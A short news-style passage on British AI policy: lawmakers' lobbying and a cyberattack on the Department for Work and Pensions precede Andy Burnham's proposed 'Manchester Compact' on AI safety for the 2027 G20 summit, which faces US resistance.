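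ControlAI would have expected Britain to move first, because it has briefed lawmakers longest there. Some evidence supports this. In September, more than 70 lawmakers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency. Within three months he had proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, and a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He told MPs that AI might come to develop itself with little or no human involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

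Shortly before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. He said the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not established who was responsible. The attack may have influenced him more than the letter did. His compact would keep people in control of AI systems, require developers to report incidents, let independent experts assess how companies manage risks, and spread AI's benefits. It would not ban superintelligence, and it would need the agreement of the US government, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
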